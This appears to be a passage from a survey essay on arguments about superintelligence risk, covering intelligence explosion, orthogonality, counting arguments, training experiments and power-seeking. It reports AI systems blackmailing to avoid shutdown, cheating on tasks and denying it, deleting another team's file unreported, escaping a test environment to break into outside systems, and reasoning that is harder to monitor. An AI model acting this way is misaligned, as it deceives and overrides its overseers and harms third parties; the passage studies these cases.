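Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra chips. They fitted two models to data from leading AI companies and got opposite answers. In their main model, researchers can easily make up for missing chips, and an intelligence explosion remains possible. The other model accounts for the growing size of the newest AI systems, on which researchers have to test their ideas. In that model, adding researchers achieves little without adding chips, and vice versa.

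People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. But the gain disappears if ideas must be tested at full scale and full scale keeps growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks go away.

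Robin Hanson, the economist who collected the comments on Vinge's paper, raised a different objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that progress comes from many small improvements, spread across many firms that trade with one another and copy what works. He thought a single project was unlikely to outgrow everyone else, because it would have to match the whole economy's improvements on its own.

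Two mathematical results from 2026 give Hanson's objection some support. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic and a colleague at New York University had a stronger one, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The rival caught up within about two months, so it had not fallen hopelessly behind. But Hanson's objection is about who gets ahead, and it has little bearing on how fast the whole group moves. He has suggested that an economy of machine workers could double in weeks or months. If several companies race at that speed, people have no more time to test and correct the results than if one company did.

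In his comment on Chalmers's paper, Hanson also called its conclusion too weak to matter, arguing that other kinds of growth would lead to superintelligence anyway. IQ scores, for instance, had been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that at that rate, scores would rise only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

### Language models and the record of 2026

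Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, expects machines to reach human level but thinks language models are the wrong design. They produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance e of sending the answer off course, an answer of n pieces stays correct with probability (1−e)^n. At an error rate of 1 percent, fewer than one in a hundred answers of 500 pieces would be correct. LeCun also argues that language models have no proper model of the physical world and so cannot plan in it.

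The argument about errors wrongly assumes that e stays fixed and that the system never notices a mistake. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites these estimates. In March 2024 the figure for Anthropic's best model was about four minutes. A year later it was an hour and a half, and a year after that 12 hours. If errors occur at a steady rate during a task, that rate fell about 180-fold in two years.

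In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician with the stronger Navier–Stokes result, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. Williams reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day. Such a checker also deals with LeCun's problem, because an AI system can discard a wrong step and try again. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

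Forecasts that language models could not keep up long chains of reasoning, or could never contribute to a major new theorem, were wrong. Chalmers was also too cautious when he wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. In mathematics and programming, AI has reached the level of skilled professionals in about half that time. Enthusiasts got dates wrong too, as Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. LeCun's point about the physical world still holds, because code and proofs can be checked automatically, unlike most human work. But his point only casts doubt on one route to superintelligence, and he does not deny that there are others.

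The speed of progress depends most on whether AI can do AI research. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

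In a more open-ended test, human researchers and AI agents worked on the problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

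AI models are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path. By April 2026 the best model's suggestion beat the human choice 64 percent of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. By August its AI agents put in 3.1 working days for each day of human work, but people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

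None of these figures measures progress itself. In a poll, Anthropic's research staff estimated that they produce about four times as much as they would without AI, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Sceptics often cited that result, but it no longer applies to the tools AI companies use.

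The best evidence comes from METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) METR found no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. It attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. However, according to a summary by the organisation Globaia, the AI mostly helps human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

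*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Eryk Salvaggio, 2026) gives reasons for caution. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and removed from the published version the evidence METR had found most useful, in the same month that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80 percent. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI did little of the research. It links the change to the rise of models that reason step by step.

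If METR is right, though, a doubling of overall progress may understate how much AI is speeding up research. The blogger Linch points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that AI speeds up research without directly supplying more chips or data, and that research has diminishing returns. So to double overall progress, AI must have made the research itself much more than twice as fast. No AI has yet trained its successor without people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he sees a better than 60 percent chance that one will by the end of 2028. For that to happen, AI would have to become good at choosing research directions, and the evidence that it is improving at this is still narrow.

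### When a slow arrival helps

More time lets people test a system and repair its faults before anyone builds a more powerful one. Suppose testing and repairs take six months. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the fourth doubling takes six months and every later one takes less, so repairs fall further behind. With r at 0.7, there is always enough time. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns of the fast case, in which abilities grow faster than anyone can measure them or test safeguards.

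A slow arrival of superintelligence, or a slow spread of AI through the economy, helps only if faults appear early enough for regulators to deal with them. Industry adopted asbestos over many decades, but the slow pace gave little protection because the cancers it causes usually appear 20 years or more after exposure. A fault in an AI could also stay hidden for years if the AI behaved well until it was strong enough to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Such an AI might produce good results throughout ten years of testing.

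Some faults do show early. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down part of its training system, paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and restored the system with tighter restrictions. In August, it placed further limits on its Astra model for security reasons. In the work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59 percent in a week, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. OpenAI concludes that when new controls restrict one use of computing power, that power will shift to other uses, so slowing a single model may do little to slow a company.

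Faults may also become harder to see as AI takes over the research. Anthropic writes that the misalignment that is rare in today's models could grow more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. More time might prevent this, but only if people can still check research they no longer do themselves.

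## Would a superintelligence share human values?

Extra time for testing helps only if something may be wrong with the machine's goals. Goertzel complained that Bostrom had shown harmful goals to be possible and then wrote as though they were likely. People on both sides of the argument often run three different claims together:

- A superintelligence whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare could exist.
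- Whoever builds a superintelligence will probably end up with one like that.
- The training methods that companies use today produce such goals.

Philosophers can argue about what kinds of superintelligence could exist, but they cannot say how likely each kind is without knowing how people will build it. Only experiments can show what current methods produce, and so far researchers can run them only on systems well short of superintelligence.

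### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal", meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as independent, like positions along two perpendicular axes.

*Bostrom on superintelligence* (2014) explains that the thesis depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence. He means skill at means-end reasoning, which is working out how to bring about a given result. People who think intelligence includes wisdom or kindness will reject the thesis, but this disagreement is mostly about what the word means. Bostrom is worried about a machine that is extremely good at getting results and has no wisdom at all.

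Bostrom writes "more or less" because he allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an agent whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. But the thesis is only about what is possible in principle, so it is not an estimate of how likely such a machine is.

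### Hume, Kant and the moral machine

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers connects the thesis to an old disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that we use reason to work out how to get what we want, but that reason does not determine what to want. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Kant thought that a fully rational agent would be moral, because it is irrational to act on principles that one could not want everyone to follow.

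If Hume is right, more intelligence makes a machine better at pursuing its goals but does not improve the goals themselves. Safety then depends on the people who train it. This view is also somewhat reassuring, since a machine with decent final goals would not reason its way out of them.

If Kant is right, a sufficiently rational machine would be moral even if its makers had been careless, but this would protect people less than it seems to. A system could be extremely good at working out how to achieve its goals without being rational in Kant's fuller sense, and it could do enormous damage before it became so. A moral machine also might not favor humans. It could conclude that people's interests deserve no more weight than those of the animals they farm, and refuse any order it thought wrong. Someone who wants machines to obey would call that a failure of alignment.

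Relying on the machine's own morality means assuming that there is a moral truth, that the machine would discover it, and that the discovery would change its behavior. Yudkowsky gave up his early belief that intelligence brings morality because he came to doubt the last assumption. Current AI models provide a little evidence about it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) prints the reasoning of a model in a fictional test. The model reads a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It writes that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then decides to do it because being shut down would stop it from serving American interests, its main instruction.

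So the model could recognise blackmail, but that was not enough to stop it from blackmailing. A Kantian can correctly reply that the model was not fully rational. But this leaves open how rational a machine must be before it acts morally, and nobody can say whether a superintelligence would be that rational.

### The analogy with evolution

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that harmful goals are likely, not just possible. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured whatever helped creatures pass on their genes but produced people who want other things that once went along with doing so. Sweetness was once a reliable sign of energy in food, so people came to like sweet things for their own sake. People now sweeten drinks with sucralose, which supplies almost no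 energy, and many use contraception.

Companies train an AI by rewarding outputs that score well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this produces a system that wants various things that went along with good scores in training, and that a superintelligence would no longer need to please anyone to get them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by critics of their book, summarizes their thesis that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough.

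The example of sweetness shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another, and that the difference may not show until circumstances change. Nobody watching early humans gather fruit could have distinguished a taste for sugar from a desire for energy. But we can't infer from this example how big the difference will be in an AI. Evolution also produced parents who love their children, which is much closer to what it selected for.

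Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who are optimistic about alignment, think the comparison with evolution is misleading. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), they point out that developers have far more control than evolution had. Evolution could only select genes, which set up a brain that then learns for itself, and the feedback was little more than how many offspring survived. The standard training method calculates which small change to each of an AI's billions of internal connections would improve its output, then makes it. Developers also choose the training examples and can start again if they dislike the result.

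This is a good reason to expect a closer match than evolution achieved. But the method adjusts the connections based only on outputs. If two goals lead to the same output on every training example, training can't distinguish them, and the developers can correct the wrong one only after it leads to a different output. They could have trained away a taste for sucralose only if sucralose, or something like it, had been among the examples.

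*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also criticizes the book for offering no theory that data could refute. The criticism is fair when applied to the book's boldest conclusion, since no experiment on a weak system can show what a superintelligence would do. But the analogy also implies a more modest claim that data could refute, that an AI will behave in ways its makers didn't intend when it meets situations unlike its training.

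Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a simple case of this when they trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. Moving the coin in only a few per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. An optimist can point out how small a change this was. But the researchers had to know which two goals to distinguish, which is easy in a video game with one coin.

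### The argument from counting goals

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes a second argument that a superintelligence is unlikely to share human values, one that does not rely on biology. It holds that a superintelligence could end up with any of a vast number of possible goals, and that only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless there is good reason to think that training selects for those goals, the superintelligence will probably end up with others.

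Carlsmith applied a version of this argument to schemers, meaning AIs that want power and behave well in training to hide it. A schemer could have almost any final goal, because pretending to be good would help it get through training whatever it wanted. An AI that behaves well for honest reasons must have one of a much smaller set of goals, so many more possible schemers than honest AIs would do well in training.

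Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that training does not draw goals at random, so the number of possible schemers is no evidence of how likely we are to get one. They show that the same reasoning would falsely imply that machine learning hardly ever works, because for any set of training data, far more possible networks memorise the examples and fail on new ones than learn the underlying pattern. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument to the creationist claim that evolution could never have found useful proteins because so few of the possible proteins are useful.

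The objection matters because the chance of getting the intended goal depends on how likely training makes each goal, as well as on how many goals fit the training examples. Suppose a million unintended goals fit the examples as well as the intended one. If all are equally likely, the intended goal has about one chance in a million. If training makes the intended goal a million times more likely than each unintended one, its chance is one half.

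A million-fold advantage is more plausible than it sounds. Suppose training prefers simple goals, and each extra bit of information needed to specify a goal halves its likelihood. An intended goal 20 bits simpler than each of its rivals would then be about a million times as likely as each of them, since 2^20 is just over a million. But an unintended goal could have the same advantage. For example, "get the highest score" may well be simpler than "do what people would want if they understood the situation".

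Defenders of the counting argument answer the comparison with memorising in two ways. First, they say that engineers had already solved that problem when Belrose and Pope wrote. Earlier networks often memorised their data, and it took years of work to find methods that prevented it. Nobody yet has a method that reliably prevents scheming, and with a superintelligence there may be no second try. Second, they say that networks do well on new data that resembles their training data, but the worry is about how a superintelligence would behave in situations unlike any in its training.

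Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible goals does not, by itself, give a probability of disaster. That probability depends on which goals training favours, and their essay does not show that training favours the intended ones. Researchers are starting to measure directly what training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which pressures make a given trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results.

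The range of safe motives may also be larger than the argument implies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, argues that an AI with quite alien motives can be safe if it follows instructions in the situations where disobeying would be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system with alien motives will follow instructions only until it has a better option. They disagree about whether an AI would keep following instructions as it became much more powerful, and neither the analogy with evolution nor the counting of goals can settle that.

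### Experiments on training and values

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can, surprisingly, make it behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same set.

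The researchers also trained the model on the same faulty code but changed the requests to say that the user wanted the code for a computer security class. The effect almost disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant it was, and writing faulty code for a class doesn't suggest bad character. Nobody had tried to teach it hostility to humans, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers do not get what they train for. An optimist can reply that good character might also spread from narrow examples if bad character does.

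Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested that possibility after models from several companies resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas in 2025. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any cases in which the model acts on its own using software tools. They suggest that the model, in situations the training didn't cover, relied on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about rebellious machines. In one scenario, the model behaved better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name.

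To reduce misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4, researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. Its average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on new examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

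The researchers had more success with training examples that were less like the tests, in which a human user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives advice. A small set of these did as well as a set of direct examples 28 times larger, and the model also did better on a broader check for misconduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how the company wants Claude to behave, the rate of misconduct rose to 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

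This is the best evidence so far that training can instil something broader than a list of forbidden acts. But the researchers do not claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", which suggests that they had not fully absorbed the training. The difference was still there in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods.

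Developers have been less able to remove traits from models than their control over the training data would suggest. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a training stage at Google DeepMind in which a model imitates answers written by a "teacher" model. They found that deleting the examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove it. For certain small sets of questions, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's stopped the blackmail in the fictional test, but dropping the questions did not. They do not yet know which features of the remaining examples pass the trait on.

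*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written from inside Anthropic, is more pessimistic than Kutasov's account. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after many attempts, and their first attempt is an example of what Lindsey describes.

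Fixing an AI's faults may soon require few people when the faults are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten, and they also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. But the agents had public tests for all ten faults, which gave them a score to improve, and they would have no such score for a fault that no one has thought to test for.

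### How often the newest models cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. It shows that a model can pursue the measure its makers used while ignoring what they wanted. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

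By December the differences between models were very large. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

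| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates for Google DeepMind's three models range from 8 to nearly 63 per cent, so modern training does not inevitably produce a high rate. This supports the view that companies can fix these problems when they try. However, the tests involve fairly minor misdeeds, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that such cheating is a warning about what the same model would do when more is at stake.

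Some evidence supports that. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

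A low rate of cheating in one setting may not hold in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem, without seeing teammates' work, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one. The agents' honesty when working alone evidently did not come from a firm commitment to honesty.

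Newer models do not always behave better. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, during a simulated cybersecurity exercise, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside the exercise more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Testers had switched off its usual safeguards against such attacks. This is weak evidence against the hope that intelligence brings morality, though none of these models is close to fully rational in Kant's sense.

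OpenAI then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests.

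Optimists can fairly say that the system worked, because tests found a fault, the company gave up a release, and a better-behaved model followed within weeks. The cautious reading, also correct, is that OpenAI had strong reasons to train an honest model, has as much experience as anyone, and still produced one it did not trust. The episode shows that present methods can produce traits that developers did not intend, and that developers can sometimes find and reduce them before release.

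### What good behaviour now can prove

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic about current models but very worried about future ones. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would want. He worries about future models because people can still check most of what current ones do, but this gets harder as the systems become more capable than their overseers.

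Checking is already becoming harder in one respect. Today's models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

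A model may also recognise a test. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose basic training came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it. Newer models may well have read about it, so a good result from one of them is harder to interpret.

A more basic difficulty, which would remain even with perfect secrecy, is that people have to infer how an AI would act with real power from how it acts without it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, separates situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue from safe ones, in which it could not. People can test an AI repeatedly only in the safe situations, because a failure in the dangerous ones might be irreversible.

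Carlsmith thinks this inference could be sound. Developers would first get an AI to follow instructions in safe situations and make sure it was not faking. They would then study how its behaviour carries over between different kinds of situation, until they could predict what it would do in a dangerous one. They would also give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Kutasov's experiments are an early example of such study, since they measured which lessons carried over to situations unlike the training. Detecting fakery is harder, because an AI preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass every test run in a safe situation.

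## Would it seek power?

Premise 4 is that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain power and to resist correction. If so, an AI with goals its makers never intended is unlikely to pursue them harmlessly.

### Why a coffee robot might guard its off switch

Suppose a robot's only instruction is to fetch a cup of coffee. It doesn't fear death or value its own existence. But it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so if it can work this out, it has a reason to stop anyone from doing so. The same would be true of nearly any other errand.

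In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) made this into a general argument that a harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless system. He argued that, unless carefully designed, almost all advanced AI systems will protect themselves, resist changes to their goals, and try to acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives".

Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because the trouble that follows from not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. Bostrom's own list of useful means consists of survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

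He also gave exceptions. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, but it does have reason to ensure that some copy keeps its goals. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it. An agent with access to good advice may not need more intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also become less useful, as it does for the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock for life.

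The pursuit of resources is the hardest case to limit. Even an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Bostrom thinks it would continue as long as doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do. An agent that lacks the technology to expand easily, or has rivals as strong as itself, may often gain too little from further expansion to justify it.

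So the coffee robot has a reason to resist being switched off, though that reason may be weak. Its designers could also tell it to accept shutdown, but that instruction would have to outweigh the goal of getting the coffee in every situation the robot met, including ones nobody had thought of.

### The theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the argument into mathematics. In a simple example of the idea, shutdown leads to one outcome, and staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If we don't know how the agent ranks the four outcomes and treat every ranking as equally likely, each outcome has a one in four chance of being its favourite. The agent therefore has a three in four chance of needing to stay on to get its favourite, even if it doesn't care about survival itself. If staying on led to 99 outcomes,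 the chance would be 99 in 100.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. In a simple example, shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the shutdown outcome is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the other three is worth 3/4 on average. By this measure, the agent has more power if it stays on.

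The full theorem holds even if some goals are likelier than others. It starts from any goal and shuffles which outcomes earn which rewards. If one action offers everything another does, once the outcomes are relabelled, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the other. In the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost ends the game by catching the player, most possible scoring rules favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the real one.

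The proof covers agents that always find the best plan in a finite world they can observe completely, and it counts every shuffled version of a goal equally. Real AI systems do not meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally and that designers try to choose good goals, but they expected their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

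Turner has since become a sharp critic of how people use the theorem. He argues that rewards adjust a network during training, and that the finished network need not seek them. Other researchers extended the result to trained systems by assuming that training picks at random among the goals that fit its rewards. He objected that this assumption does not describe language models. He now considers it a serious error to have studied optimal behaviour at all, though he still thinks the theorems reveal something about systems that plan to reach their own goals.

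The philosopher David Thorstad, who also doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming, raises another objection to the voting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options produces many more versions of him that would commit a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

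Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how outcomes are counted. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with ten harmless states that the agent can never leave, and in each it counts sheep in a different way. The agent's favourite outcome is then harmless in ten cases out of 13. Either this trick would make AI safe, or a clever agent would see that the ten ways of counting sheep are much the same. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, which would mean that the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

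A defender could reply that an agent free to act in the world can count sheep too, so staying on still offers more options. That fixes the count, but it gives no reason to think that training is equally likely to produce each possible goal. Belrose and Pope found the same gap in the argument from counting goals. The theorem does show that staying on is useful for most goals that a capable planner that cares about distant results could have. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such a planner, and with which goals.

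### LeCun on the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun argues that people who fear AI are imagining it as human. Like Pinker, he traces the wish to dominate to evolution, which shaped humans as a social species whose members compete for rank. He sees no need for engineers to build that wish into AI.

They are probably right about where the human wish comes from. But Bostrom starts from the same observation and expects an artificial mind to lack any human motive that nobody put there. The coffee robot does not want to dominate anyone. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares the case to driving, where people have different destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel at some point. On this view, a machine that is indifferent to people can be dangerous without malice.

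LeCun's argument still removes part of the danger. Unlike most human tyrants, an AI that didn't want power for its own sake would not seek it for a task that didn't need it, and would have no reason to keep it once it stopped being useful. However, an AI could come to want power without having evolved to. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about people who wanted power, and they might pick up the desire by imitation.

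### How much power is worth seeking

Two philosophers accept that power is useful but deny that this leads to disaster. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it makes sense to pursue. A billion dollars would help him get many things he wants, but he won't try to make it, because trying would take too much of his time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to hoard resources or make itself more intelligent.

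Gallow then grants Bostrom a great deal. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires come at random from all possible desires and asks which choices it is more likely to make. He finds three biases:

- It leans towards actions whose results it can predict.
- It leans towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and a change of desires would make it take the first. If it already prefers the first, the change makes no difference to which prize it gets. If it prefers the second, the change costs it the prize it wants.
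- It leans towards actions that leave it more choices later. If it sees one of ten prizes each day and the game ends when it takes one, then on the first day it will wait in nine cases out of ten.

The prize game is the shutdown example in another form, so Gallow and Turner agree about it. They disagree about what follows from it. Gallow points out that a tendency to favour more choices is different from a tendency to favour survival. In a game where the safe option ends play, but anyone who survives a round of Russian roulette gets to choose again, his agent is more likely to pull the trigger, other things being equal. A world without people might also offer the agent fewer choices, because other minds keep forcing decisions on it. And an option can be more likely than another yet still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034,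 but they are very unlikely to pick either.

Thorstad adds that the case for danger requires an AI that would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He notes that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause disaster, an AI would have to give far too little weight to what happens to humanity, or want something else so strongly that humanity's fate no longer affected its choices.

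Both are right that the usefulness of power does not by itself make a takeover likely, but their examples rest on different kinds of restraint. Gallow is deterred by the time needed and the risk of failure, which both shrink as an agent becomes more capable. He replies that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is guessing at its desires. That is true of some drawbacks, but a more capable agent is less likely to fail whatever it wants, and a goal with no end date leaves plenty of time for the effort to prove worthwhile.

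*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis contains some truth but is unlikely to predict much, because without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence might be such an agent, so premise 4 looks weak for today's systems and more plausible for the ones people worry about.

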